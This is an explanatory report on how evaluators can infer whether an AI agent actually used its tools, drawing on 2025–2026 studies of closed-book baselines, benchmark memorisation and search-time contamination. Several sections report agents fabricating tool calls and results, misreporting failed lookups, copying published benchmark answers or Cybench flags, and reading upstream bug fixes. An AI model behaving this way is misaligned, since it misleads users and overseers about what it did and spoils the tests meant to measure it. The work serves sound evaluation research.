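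To check such an answer, the grader can rerun the program and also give the same model the task with all tools removed, as a control (a closed-book run). Jia warns that several 2026 models have retrieval or other tools switched on by default, so the grader must confirm they are off. Some outputs, such as running time or the name of a temporary file, depend on the machine. A model cannot derive these from the source code, but the grader usually cannot reproduce them either.

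### Old facts, quotations and links

A correct answer about an old, widely published fact doesn't show whether an agent used a tool. An agent will give the boiling point of water or the year of the Moon landing correctly whether it searches or not, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Checking the answer further doesn't help, because the grader already knows it would match the record in either case.

Obscure facts are better evidence of a lookup only if the model has not memorized them, and models have memorized more than one might expect. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 for the month-end share prices of 50 large American companies. Given four options, it chose correctly in 59 percent of cases, more than twice the rate of guessing, while claiming to know only 5 percent. It denied knowing Chevron's closing price for January 2006, then gave the correct value, 59.38, as a guess. Recognizing a price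 among four options is easier than producing it, so these figures overstate how often an agent would write such a price unaided. Still, a model may have memorized a fact even if the fact is obscure and the model denies knowing it. The only direct test is to run the model without tools, and a single failed attempt is not conclusive because the model might succeed on the next.

A long quotation is nearly impossible to guess word for word, but a model may have memorized a famous passage or received the text in its prompt. Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude Opus 5, for example, includes a quotation from the company's blog and permits the model to cite it directly, so the model can reproduce that text exactly without opening the page. A grader should compare a quotation with the page character by character and search the prompt for it. Titles and links are easier to guess, because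 many websites build addresses from the date and headline.

### Today's date and time

An agent cannot learn today's date from its training, but the harness often supplies it. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, Claude's website and mobile apps provide the date at the start of every conversation. These prompts don't apply to the API, where developers may or may not add the date themselves.

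A correct date is evidence of a tool call only if the grader has confirmed that the prompt contains no date. It is then fairly good evidence, because without a tool the agent would have to guess the right day from the months since its training. A time of day that is correct to the minute is even stronger evidence, provided that no message in the conversation has a timestamp.

### Precision and a confident tone

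An agent can write decimals, tables and phrases such as "as of today" just as easily without a tool. Sethi and colleagues illustrate fabrication with an example in which a tool returns an unreadable account balance and the agent reports "$4,182.30", with the same two decimals a real balance would have. As with the stock count, such precision is useful only once the grader checks the figure.

A model's statements about where its knowledge comes from also depend heavily on how the user asks. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if on a particular past date, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39 to 1 percent, but its accuracy hardly changed, from 76 to 75 percent.

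### Two answers, sentence by sentence

On Thursday, December 3, 2026, a shop manager asks whether the shop can deliver 500 kettles by Friday. The agent's prompt contains the date, the price list and a stock report from 8:00 that morning, with a count for each warehouse. The agent can also query the stock database. The tables below show two possible replies. Suppose the grader checks the stock levels, prices, orders and delivery times in both and finds them correct.

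The first reply sounds well researched:

| Sentence | How the agent could write it without a query | Does it count once checked? |
|---|---|---|
| "As of today, Thursday, December 3, 2026, our live inventory shows excellent availability." | The date is in the prompt, and "live inventory" is only a phrase. The morning report shows that stock is high. | No |
| "At £34.99 each, 500 kettles come to £17,495.00." | The price is in the prompt and the quantity is in the question. The rest is simple multiplication. | No |
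| "We can fill the order in full." | This is a yes-or-no answer, and the report makes "yes" the obvious choice. | Hardly |
| "A next-day courier will deliver by Friday." | This follows from general knowledge of what next-day delivery means. | No |

The second is plainer:

| Sentence | How the agent could write it without a query | Does it count once checked? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, Leeds has 412 kettles and Bristol has 227." | Both counts are in the morning report. | Hardly, though it would be strong evidence without the report |
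| "Order 7730518, placed at 9:14 today, reserves 85 of the Leeds kettles." | The agent would have to invent a private order number, a time and a quantity, and get all three right. The order is more recent than the report. | Yes, strongly |
| "That leaves 554 available." | This follows from the previous two sentences. | It adds nothing |
| "A next-day courier will deliver by Friday." | As in the first reply. | No |

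Only the sentence about order 7730518 gives the grader good reason to believe the agent queried the database. If the database had no such order, the same sentence would suggest that the agent made it up.

### The types ranked

The table ranks types of data from strongest to weakest evidence of a lookup. The ranking applies when the grader has found a match and the value is not in the prompt, except for the date and time, which usually are in the prompt.

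| Type of data | Main threat to the inference | How easy it is to guess | What the grader needs | Strength of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private records and identifiers | An unnoticed copy in the prompt | Very hard for long numbers, easy for statuses | The private system and the full prompt | Very strong |
| State of files and databases | Conventions, or the agent's own edits | Hard for sizes and row counts, easy for names and defaults | A copy from the time of the run | Very strong to weak |
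| Live values | The last value in memory | Hard for fast-moving, precise values, easy for stable ones | A record from the time of the run | Strong to weak |
| Events after the training cutoff | Later training, or prediction | Hard for unexpected details, easy for scheduled events | A dated report and the latest possible training date | Strong to weak |
| Code output and long calculations | Written reasoning | Depends on shortcuts and the model | A rerun and a closed-book run | Moderate to very weak |
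| Exact quotations, titles and links | Memory, or predictable addresses | Hard for long quotations, easier for titles and links | The original page and a closed-book run | Moderate to weak |
| Obscure old facts | Memory | Varies | A closed-book run | Weak unless the closed-book run fails |
| Today's date and time | The prompt | Easy with a date in the prompt, hard without one | The full prompt | Usually none |
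| Widely published old facts | Memory | No guess needed | No check helps | None |

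## How often can a model answer from memory what it was meant to look up?

Benchmark designers write some questions to require a web search. In 2026, leading models answered many of these questions correctly without a search tool. A grader who knows how often this happens can estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a correct answer when the agent didn't use the tool.

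A closed-book run measures how often a model can answer without its tools by taking them away. For the stock agent, the tester would remove the database tool but leave the morning report in the prompt, so the run would also count answers copied from the report. Most published experiments give the model only the question, so their scores don't include copied answers.

### Search benchmarks with the search removed

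*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports closed-book runs on four benchmarks. BrowseComp has questions about facts that normally take long browsing to find, and BrowseComp-ZH is its Chinese equivalent. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level academic questions, and GAIA has assistant tasks that require several tools. Each model had four tries at each question, and its score, pass@4, is the percentage of questions it got right at least once.

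Across 24 pairings of a model with a benchmark, closed-book pass@4 (the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in four tries without tools) averaged 38.9 percent and ranged from 20.4 to 62.0 percent. Kimi K2.6 had the highest score, on BrowseComp-ZH. MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5 percent on the original BrowseComp. Seed 2.0 scored 50.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, and tools added only 8.0 points.

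These scores don't show that the models had memorized the benchmarks, because a model that knows a lot about films, universities and football clubs can sometimes work out who fits a list of clues without having seen the question. However, *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that BrowseComp answers have appeared in public data. Either way, a grader can't assume that a correct answer required a search.

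The instruction to commit to a best guess when uncertain probably raised the models' closed-book scores, since an agent in ordinary use might say that it didn't know. The scores are therefore closer to the most these models can do without tools than to how they would perform if not urged to guess.

### Searching without finding the answer

An agent can also search and still answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* examines this with BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, labeled by which answers they support. The experimenters deleted the supporting documents from the search index and kept the irrelevant and misleading ones, so agents could still search but could not find support for the right answer.

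Average pass@4 across six models was 26.1 percent closed-book and 6.2 percent with this crippled search. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5 to 8.0 percent, and Kimi K2.6 from 25.5 to 2.3 percent. The agents evidently abandoned many answers they could have given from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* attributes this to agents that search mainly to confirm their own guesses and go astray when they can't find confirmation. The instructions may also explain part of the drop, because the closed-book prompt asked for an educated guess, while the default search prompt told agents to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation.

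The remaining 6.2 percent of runs could mislead graders. A transcript might show several searches, each with results, followed by a correct answer that none of the results contained.

Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, found many more such cases with easier questions. They replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote a document for each query, and in one condition they told it to put severe factual errors in every document. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from a few Wikipedia articles, GPT-5-mini at medium reasoning effort still answered 60 percent of the questions correctly.

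Even when all the supporting documents were available, agents often made little use of them. *LiveBrowseComp* traced the key information in each search query to where it first appeared. For every model traced, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved, and late in the runs the share exceeded 60 percent. After a search returned a supporting document, the evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 24.7 to 32.2 percent of the time, depending on the model. This measure would miss evidence that an agent used later.

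Checking a guess is a good reason to search, but if the guess was right, the agent would have given the same answer without searching.

### Questions that fall outside memory

*LiveBrowseComp* also introduces a benchmark of the same name, with 335 questions intended to be beyond any model's memory. Its makers drew candidate events from public databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. They then applied four filters:

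- They discarded an event if its core facts could be established from information more than 90 days old.
- They kept only obscure events, such as films with few votes and no box-office revenue, because developers can add famous news to a model within days through further training.
- They discarded facts that might soon change, such as box-office totals and league standings.
- They searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones a question relied on. If they found a substitute for every recent page, they discarded the question.

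One question is based on the release of an eight-minute documentary in March 2026. It describes the film's themes and its two production companies, one of which shares its name with a budgeting method from the 1970s, and asks for the title.

Every model scored below 2 percent closed-book. With search, the 11 models averaged between 28.0 and 43.2 percent per try, compared with 51.4 to 77.3 percent on BrowseComp. Human searchers, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 31 percent of the new questions and 30 percent of BrowseComp's. The new questions therefore seem about as hard to research as BrowseComp's, and the models probably scored lower because memory helped them less. Some models' scores fell more than others'. GLM 5.1 beat DeepSeek-V3.2 by 16.6 points on BrowseComp but trailed it by 3.7 points on the new questions.

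A question that starts from a recent clue can still have an older answer. One sample question starts from a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026 but asks for the year of an older one, which is 2020. An agent could guess that year without following any of the clues.

Wang and colleagues set the stricter condition that each answer must depend on information from after January 1, 2026. Their benchmark, EvoBrowseComp, has 400 English and 400 Chinese questions. AI agents wrote the questions from live web pages and discarded older facts that seemed too well known. With tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2 percent on the English questions and 38.3 percent on the Chinese ones. Without tools, it scored 9.0 and 14.0 percent. Most other models scored below 5 percent without tools.

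Some of these closed-book successes cannot be memories of the new facts. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly answered 6.3 percent of the English questions and 10.3 percent of the Chinese ones without tools, although it came out in December 2025, before the cutoff for new information. It must have guessed or inferred those answers, unless some questions did not depend on new information. DeepSeek-V3.2 also powered the agents that wrote the questions, which may have made its guesses better than average. These correct answers still count toward the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

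### Likelihood ratios from paired scores

Dividing a model's score with tools by its closed-book score estimates the likelihood ratio for a correct answer. The last column of the table assumes even prior odds.

| Model and benchmark | With tools | Closed-book | Likelihood ratio | Probability of tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0, Humanity's Last Exam | 58.2% | 50.2% | 1.2 | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5, BrowseComp | 73.0% | 44.5% | 1.6 | 62% |
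| Claude Opus 4.8, EvoBrowseComp (Chinese) | 38.3% | 14.0% | 2.7 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, BrowseComp | 69.8% | 20.4% | 3.4 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, EvoBrowseComp (English) | 46.2% | 9.0% | 5.1 | 84% |
| MiniMax M2.5, LiveBrowseComp | 28.0% | under 2% | over 14 | over 93% |
| GLM-5, EvoBrowseComp (English) | 39.2% | 1.1% | 36 | 97% |

A correct answer from MiniMax M2.5 is weak evidence that it searched if the question is from BrowseComp, but strong evidence if it is from LiveBrowseComp. Even the highest ratio in the table is far below the roughly 1,000 for a matching stock count.

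A wrong answer is weak evidence that the model did not use a tool. Claude Opus 4.8 got 53.8 percent of the English EvoBrowseComp questions wrong with tools and 91.0 percent wrong without them. The ratio of these error rates is 0.59, so a wrong answer lowers a 50 percent probability of tool use to 37 percent.

The figures for BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam count a question as solved if any of four tries succeeded, which overstates recall on a single answer, and a grader usually sees only one. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5 percent on BrowseComp this way without tools. It could have reached that score with a 13.7 percent chance of recalling each answer on each independent try, because 1 − (1 − 0.137)⁴ = 0.445. It could also have recalled the same 44.5 percent of answers on every try and never recalled the rest. Its closed-book score on a single try must therefore lie between 13.7 and 44.5 percent.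 Its single-try score with tools was 60.4 percent, which is between 1.4 and 4.4 times as high.

The same calculation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives a range of 3.0 to 11. These ratios may be too high, because the experimenters switched off the model's written reasoning in the closed-book run. Reasoning helps models recall facts, so an agent that reasons but doesn't search might do better than the closed-book score suggests.

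The scores with tools also include answers from memory, so the ratio compares an agent with tools to one without and cannot show that a search produced a particular answer. Subtracting the scores gives some idea of how often searches did. MiniMax M2.5 solved 73.0 percent of BrowseComp with tools and 44.5 percent without, so it solved at least 28.5 percent of the questions only with tools. Those questions make up at least 39 percent of its successes with tools, and up to 61 percent could have come from memory. For Claude Opus 4.8 on the English EvoBrowseComp questions, at least 80 percent of the successes with tools were on questions it did not solve without them.

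An average also doesn't show how recall differs between questions. A model may recall one answer every time and another never. To judge a single answer, the tester should repeat the closed-book run on that question many times. A model that recalls an answer in 16 percent of tries has about a 50 percent chance of missing it four times in a row. The tester needs 59 consecutive failures to establish, with 95 percent confidence, that the model recalls the answer in less than 5 percent of tries.

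Developers also use closed-book runs to select questions. *REDSearcher* (2026) describes a process for creating training questions in which a model without tools attempts each new question, and the developers discard those it answers correctly. If the model gets only one attempt, many questions that it can only occasionally answer from memory will pass this filter.

### Why the control needs the same model and questions

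Closed-book scores differ greatly between models. Rousseau and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini without search on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, and it answered about 2 percent correctly, while GPT-5-nano answered none. MiniMax M2.5 achieved a closed-book score of 44.5 percent, so at least one current model knows some of the benchmark's material, which Rousseau and colleagues take to be too recent for current models to know. Part of the gap arises because MiniMax M2.5 had four tries and was encouraged to guess. Still, a grader who used GPT-5-mini's closed-book score to judge MiniMax M2.5 would estimate a likelihood ratio of about 36 instead of 1.6.

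Scores differ just as much between sets of questions. On HotpotQA, GPT-5-mini answered up to 69 percent of questions correctly without search. Within HotpotQA, it did better on questions that compare two things (88.6 percent) than on questions that require finding one fact to look up another (62.8 percent). A guess is more likely to succeed when there are only two things to choose from.

Combining different sets of questions can produce a ratio of accuracy with search to accuracy without it that fits none of the sets. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini answered 81.0 percent of the HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly when every search returned an accurate document. Its closed-book score, meaning its score without search, averaged about 34 percent across the two sets, so the ratio was 2.4. On HotpotQA alone, its closed-book score was 65.5 percent, so the ratio could not exceed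 about 1.5 even if it answered every question correctly with search. On BrowseComp-Plus, its closed-book score was about 2 percent, and it must have answered at least 62 percent correctly with search to reach the combined 81.0 percent, so the ratio was roughly 30 or more. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that nobody should use HotpotQA to evaluate search agents without a closed-book baseline.

Leaving out the questions that an agent answered without searching is no substitute for this control. In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) started with 4,125 questions from five benchmarks, including HotpotQA. They removed 256 that their agent had answered without searching, reasoning that it could solve them from memory. They tested two models without retrieval on the remaining 3,869 questions and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected wording exactly.

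Without search, DeepSeek still answered 36.65 percent of these questions correctly. A single DeepSeek-V4-Flash agent that searched on every question answered 37.24 percent correctly. If both figures refer to the same version of the model, the likelihood ratio is 1.02, so a correct answer is almost no evidence of a search. Qwen3-32B answered fewer questions from memory and gained more from searching. It scored 18.58 percent without retrieval and 31.38 percent with it, for a ratio of 1.7.

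The settings have to match as well. On the English EvoBrowseComp questions, Wang and colleagues allowed 40 tool calls per question. At maximum reasoning effort, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded this limit on 75.5 percent of the questions and scored 16.5 percent. One level lower, it exceeded the limit less often and scored 34.5 percent. Its closed-book score at maximum effort was 2.0 percent. If that score is similar at the lower level, the likelihood ratio is about 8 at maximum effort and 17 at the lower level.

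### Code fixes that models have memorized

Coding agents raise a similar problem, because an agent may already have memorized the fix it is meant to work out from the code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its changes. The projects' own fixes have been public for years.

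OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized the benchmark's published repairs. GPT-5 questioned each model for up to 15 turns per task to draw out what it remembered. For some tasks, each model reproduced the published repair or exact details of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when the prompt identified the task only by its ID number. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommends that other developers do the same.

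The test shows that these models can recall repairs when pressed, but not how often they do so in ordinary runs. OpenAI gives one example from an ordinary run. The hidden tests for a bug in Django, a web framework, required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 included it, recalling in its written reasoning that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

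A grader who saw only the finished code might reasonably conclude that the agent had looked at a later version of Django, since the name would be hard to guess. Other agents have done this. In 2025, CAISI, the AI testing center at the US standards agency NIST, searched its evaluation transcripts for signs of cheating. In 2 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, OpenAI's o3 had read the maintainers' fix for the bug in a newer version of the software. Code containing the published fix can therefore come from memory or a lookup, and an agent could also work out a simple fix itself.

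### Searches that find the answer key

Sometimes an agent does search, but the result that supplies its answer is a published copy of the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, ran three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam and two other benchmarks. They logged every source and looked for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents retrieved a copy that included the correct answers on about 3 percent of the Humanity's Last Exam questions. In one run, the agent worked out its own answer, saw that the dataset gave a different one, and switched to the dataset's answer.

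To test whether the affected questions were simply easier, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15 percent, which suggests that the agents had benefited from the copies there. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam was also lower when the agents could use only pages from before the benchmark's release, so copies on other sites may have helped too.

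A closed-book run does not reveal whether an agent found the answer key and copied it. Such an agent fails without tools and succeeds with them, which produces a high likelihood ratio, so the grader correctly concludes that it searched. This does not show that the agent researched the question. To rule out copying, the tester has to inspect the sources or block the sites that carry the answers.

CAISI found a similar problem in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which an agent must break into a system or examine its files to get a secret string called a flag. Agents often tried to guess the flag and never succeeded, so a correct flag is excellent evidence that the agent obtained it from somewhere. But CAISI identified four cases, three with GPT-5 and one with o3, in which the agent solved a challenge by finding its flag or a walkthrough online. Agents also found a flag that somebody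 had accidentally left in a configuration file. They submitted the same flags they would have obtained by solving the challenges themselves.

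## How often do agents invent tool results, and do graders notice?

An agent that can neither recall a value nor look it up can still make one up. The more often agents do this, the weaker an unchecked number is as evidence that the agent used a tool. The stock example assumed that an agent without its database would still give a count 90 percent of the time. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how often this happens by removing agents' tools or making the tools fail, and one tested whether graders could recognize invented results.

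### When the tools are missing

*AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes an agent for engineers who print metal parts with a laser. An engineer enters the laser's power and speed, and the agent passes them to software that predicts how much molten metal will spatter and what kind of defect is likely. The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.5, which is very unlikely to have memorized this software's output.

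The agent answered 145 prompts, five times each. With its tools, it reported their results faithfully. In all 385 runs in which a tool returned a spatter value and the agent reported one, the two values agreed to within 1 percent. The agent did invent one kind of fact. When an engineer asked about settings outside the software's range, the tool returned the adjusted settings but not the range, and the agent made up a range in 8 of 50 runs. Once the tool's output included the range, the agent stated it correctly in all 50 runs.

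Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani then removed the tools and reran the same prompts, keeping the original system prompt, which told the agent to use tools for every quantitative answer. In 80.4 percent of the 725 runs, the agent wrote out a made-up tool call as text, and it never said that it had no tools. Most of these failures would be obvious to a reader, because in 62.9 percent of all runs the agent stopped after the made-up call, leaving raw markup instead of an answer. In another 17.5 percent, it also made up a result and reported it as the software's output. One such answer gave a "spatter index of 1.41" with a confidence interval.

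The instruction to use tools probably encouraged this imitation. Under a neutral prompt that described only its role, the agent wrote no made-up calls, but its inventions became harder to spot. It answered 90 percent of the 505 prediction requests with numbers, verdicts on defects or recommended settings, and never mentioned that it had no prediction software. Only 5 percent of the answers presented these results as the output of a model or database, but an engineer who assumed that the agent had its usual tools would have little reason to doubt any of the answers.

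A third prompt told the agent to say so when it had no tool and not to invent results. It said so in 80 percent of answers, but in 70 percent it then gave estimates anyway. In another 16 percent, it gave a substantive answer with no warning.

The prompt therefore greatly affects how strongly an unchecked answer indicates tool use. With its tools, the agent supplied every value requested. Without them, it answered without a warning 90 percent of the time under the neutral prompt, so such an answer is only about 1.1 times as likely from an agent with tools as from one without. This is close to the ratio of 1.06 in the stock example. Under the third prompt, the agent without tools answered without a warning 16 percent of the time, so the ratio is about 6, enough to raise a 50 percent probability of tool use to 86 percent. These ratios assume that an agent with working tools answers equally reliably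 under every prompt, but the experiment tested that only for the original one.

Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani also wrote a filter for the chat software. If no tool has returned a usable result, the filter blocks any answer that contains tool-call markup or a value in the units of the software's predictions. It blocked all 612 answers with made-up calls and none of 29 legitimate answers that needed no tool, but only 12 percent of the answers under the neutral prompt. Additional rules caught 62 percent of the unflagged answers there, but one of them, a rule against verdicts without numbers, would also have blocked 17 of the 29 legitimate answers. The filter also needs as input whether a tool returned anything, which is what an answer-only grader is trying to find out.

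### When a tool returns nothing usable

More often, the agent calls its tool but doesn't get the value it needs. Sethi and colleagues studied this case with their 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems. They forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call the tool, then returned one of eight types of unusable result. Every retry returned the same result, so the only honest reply was that the lookup had failed.

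A reply counted as dishonest if it gave a value the result didn't support, or if it gave a false reason for withholding the value, such as "I am not able to access account balances" from an agent whose tool provides them. The table shows the rates under a typical operator's prompt for the 688 questions within the tool's described purpose.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| An error message (server failure or timeout) | 0.0% |
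| A response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| No data | 8.1% |
| A response without the needed field | 14.0% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Corrupted text in place of the value | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

The tool reported success in every row but the first. The agent reported errors that the tool signalled, but when it had to work out for itself that something was wrong, it often gave a value anyway. The overall rate was 14.10 percent.

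Sethi and colleagues also count it as fabrication when the agent repeats the unusable text as if it were the answer, and a reader would notice a bank balance of "#Zx!!". The 45.3 percent figure therefore overstates how often the agent produced a believable number. But only one of 5,111 responses stated a value and added that it might be unreliable.

The rate also depended on the instructions. It fell to 10.17 percent without any instruction about tool output. In a slightly different test, it reached 24.67 percent with the default prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents. Sethi and colleagues examined the prompts of nine such frameworks and found no instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

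Requiring the model to write a status line before its answer, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", cut the dishonest rate from 14.10 to 0.87 percent, with 92 replies improving and one getting worse. The rate was 6.54 percent when the model was told to check the result but given no way to report failure. With CrewAI's prompt, the status line cut the rate by a smaller proportion, from 28.29 to 6.09 percent on the systems held back for testing.

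An answer-only grader can read this line too. When the line read "FAILED", the rest of the reply was honest more than 99 percent of the time. When the agent left the line out despite the instruction, it fabricated a value in almost half of cases. An "OK" is harder to interpret, and the grader can't verify it from the answer alone. The test forced a call every time and always made it fail, so it can't show whether an agent that skipped the call would write "OK", or how often an agent would write "FAILED" after a good result.

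### Results that are only partly there

Incomplete data can mislead an agent more than no data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks with real files and databases, and introduced faults into the tools. Of 2,100 such runs, 17.3 percent ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. DeepSeek-V4 did this in 5.5 percent of its runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9 percent. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750.

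To test whether the content of the result caused the fabrication, they kept the fault at the same point in each task and changed only what the tool returned. Misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35.2 percent of runs, an empty result in 19.8 percent, and a message that the data was unavailable in 16.0 percent.

The last figure is well above the 0.0 percent that Sethi and colleagues found for signalled errors, but the two studies used different models and tasks. Each of Sethi's questions had a single source, which never worked. Every task here had another route to the data, and an agent that tries another route can make new mistakes. Truncated results also rank very differently in the two studies. In Sethi's test the response stopped before the requested value, which left a visible gap, while in the revenue example the remaining rows looked like a complete table.

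The agents rarely questioned partial or malformed data. In 91 percent of runs with such data, they repeated the faulty call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value. The fabrication rate fell from 17.3 to 13.7 percent overall but stayed about the same on partial results (38 percent before, 40 percent after). The instruction is unlikely to help when an agent doesn't detect that rows are missing.

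The revenue example also differs from an outright invention because the agent read the file and used what it found. A grader who sees only the answer and compares $32,000 with the true total will find a mismatch and may wrongly conclude that the agent never opened the file.

*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) covers 1,275 turns from a flight-search service already in use, where the tools mostly worked. In each turn, the agent had search results and listed flights. It listed only rows that its tools had delivered in 1,245 turns, garbled real records in 25 (for example, by changing BR62 to BR68), and listed flights that did not exist in five. Those five turns came from two conversations in which the agent had never received the table the user asked for and invented flights with numbers such as UA123.

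If a table matches the record except for one digit in one flight number, a grader can infer that the agent probably looked up the data and miscopied that digit. An agent inventing the table would almost certainly get the rest wrong too.

### Search tools that refuse

A search engine usually returns something even when no page contains the answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, built a search tool that could instead report that it had found no reliable results. They edited a copy of Wikipedia to remove the passages that answered 557 questions, so a correct answer could come only from memory. Then they compared how seven agents reacted to irrelevant passages and to that report.

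After the refusal, some agents admitted much more often that they didn't know the answer. The share of these questions on which they did so rose from 23 to 97 percent on average for two Qwen3 models, and from 28 to 57 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, it rose only from 1.4 to 3.2 percent. These two models answered 39 percent of the questions correctly from memory and up to 43 percent incorrectly. The system prompt was more effective with them. When it told them to answer "unknown" if they lacked supporting evidence, they did so 17.3 percent of the time.

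Search-R1, a smaller model trained to search, gave up on fewer than 1 percent of questions. In 72 percent of its wrong answers, its reasoning described a finding it had never seen. After four refusals in a row, for example, it wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." This is true in *Hamlet*, but the model had not learned it from the search tool.

The two larger Claude models answered 54 percent of the same questions correctly with the complete index and 39 percent when the tool refused every search. A correct answer is therefore about 1.4 times as likely when the search worked. This likelihood ratio raises a 50 percent probability that the search worked to only 58 percent. A grader who saw the calls but not their results could do little better, because Sonnet 5.5 searched more often when the tool refused.

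### Missing images and broken browsers

An agent can also describe an input it never received. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI removed all the images from questions about charts. OpenAI classified 87 percent of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5's reasoning model. In a similar test with broken browsing tools, the rates were 61 and 11 percent. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing inputs and broken tools and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them, so the improvement may be smaller in situations less like this training.

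It also didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for the next two versions, and the table combines the results from both documents.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output format | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output format | – | – | 34.1% | 54% |
| Missing image, format not separated | 87% | 9% | – | – |
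| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |

The strict prompts contained instructions such as "Only output an integer." GPT-5.2 tended to follow them even when it had no image to read the integer from. The same conflict can arise in an answer-only test that accepts only a number. If the stock agent's query fails, it can't report the failure without breaking the format, and the grader loses any explanation that might have helped.

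OpenAI found much lower rates in samples of real traffic, where it judged GPT-5.2's reasoning model deceptive 1.6 percent of the time, down from 7.7 percent for GPT-5.1. These rates include misreporting which tools ran or what they returned, as well as overconfidence and other kinds of deception. OpenAI used monitors that read the model's private reasoning, so a grader who sees only the answer could not use the same method. OpenAI has since repeated its deception tests on newer models, and for GPT-5.4 Thinking it added a test for a habit it had seen in GPT-5.1 of using the calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

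### A test of the graders

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested whether graders notice invented results. The study rescored 33,583 runs by 13 agents that worked with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shop tools. All 13 models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash, are now old.

The original graders had compared each answer with a reference text, as many benchmarks do, but the references described the task and did not contain the answer. One reference was "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which a grader can't use to check the temperature in the answer.

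Gurram wrote a program that checks four things:

- whether the agent made the required calls;
- whether those calls ran with the right parameters;
- whether they left the calendar or order system in the right state;
- whether the values in the answer agree with what the correct calls return.

Most of the simulated tools always give the same result for the same request, so the program can rerun a call to get the true value. As a check, Gurram reran 10,396 logged calls, and all reproduced the original result.

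The table compares this full check with two ways of grading against the reference texts: simple text matching and a majority vote of three model graders. Each row covers 306 runs, except for o3-mini, which has 35.

| Model | Correct by text matching | Correct by model graders | Correct by full check | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3% | 48.6% | 77.1% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2% | 34.0% | 69.3% | 8.2% |
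| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.2% | 43.1% | 66.3% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 60.8% | 20.6% | 56.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68.3% | 30.4% | 47.1% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.6% | 28.1% | 32.7% | 12.1% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 63.4% | 29.4% | 5.6% | 51.0% |

Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 94 percent of these runs, yet text matching accepted 63.4 percent of its answers. The matching rule could accept an answer that contained just one of the first few longer words in the reference, so almost any made-up report about the weather in Mumbai would pass.

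The model graders were stricter but not much better at telling the agents apart. They accepted more answers from Gemini-2.0-Flash than from GPT-4.1-nano, although the full check found GPT-4.1-nano ten times as accurate and found no fabrication in its runs. They also rejected many correct answers, including a large share of o3-mini's.

In a second experiment, Gurram changed one parameter in the agent's first tool call after the agent had written it, so that a request for London's weather, for example, might return Manchester's. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, one with the change and one without, the full check found that the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. The model graders detected a rise of only 2.5 points, too small to rule out chance, and text matching showed a fall of 3.2 points. A grader without the true value can't tell that a report gives Manchester's temperature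 instead of London's.

### Graders who agree and are wrong

Human graders had the same problem. Three annotators judged 100 of the runs against the descriptive references, and all three agreed on 91. Their kappa was 0.877, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

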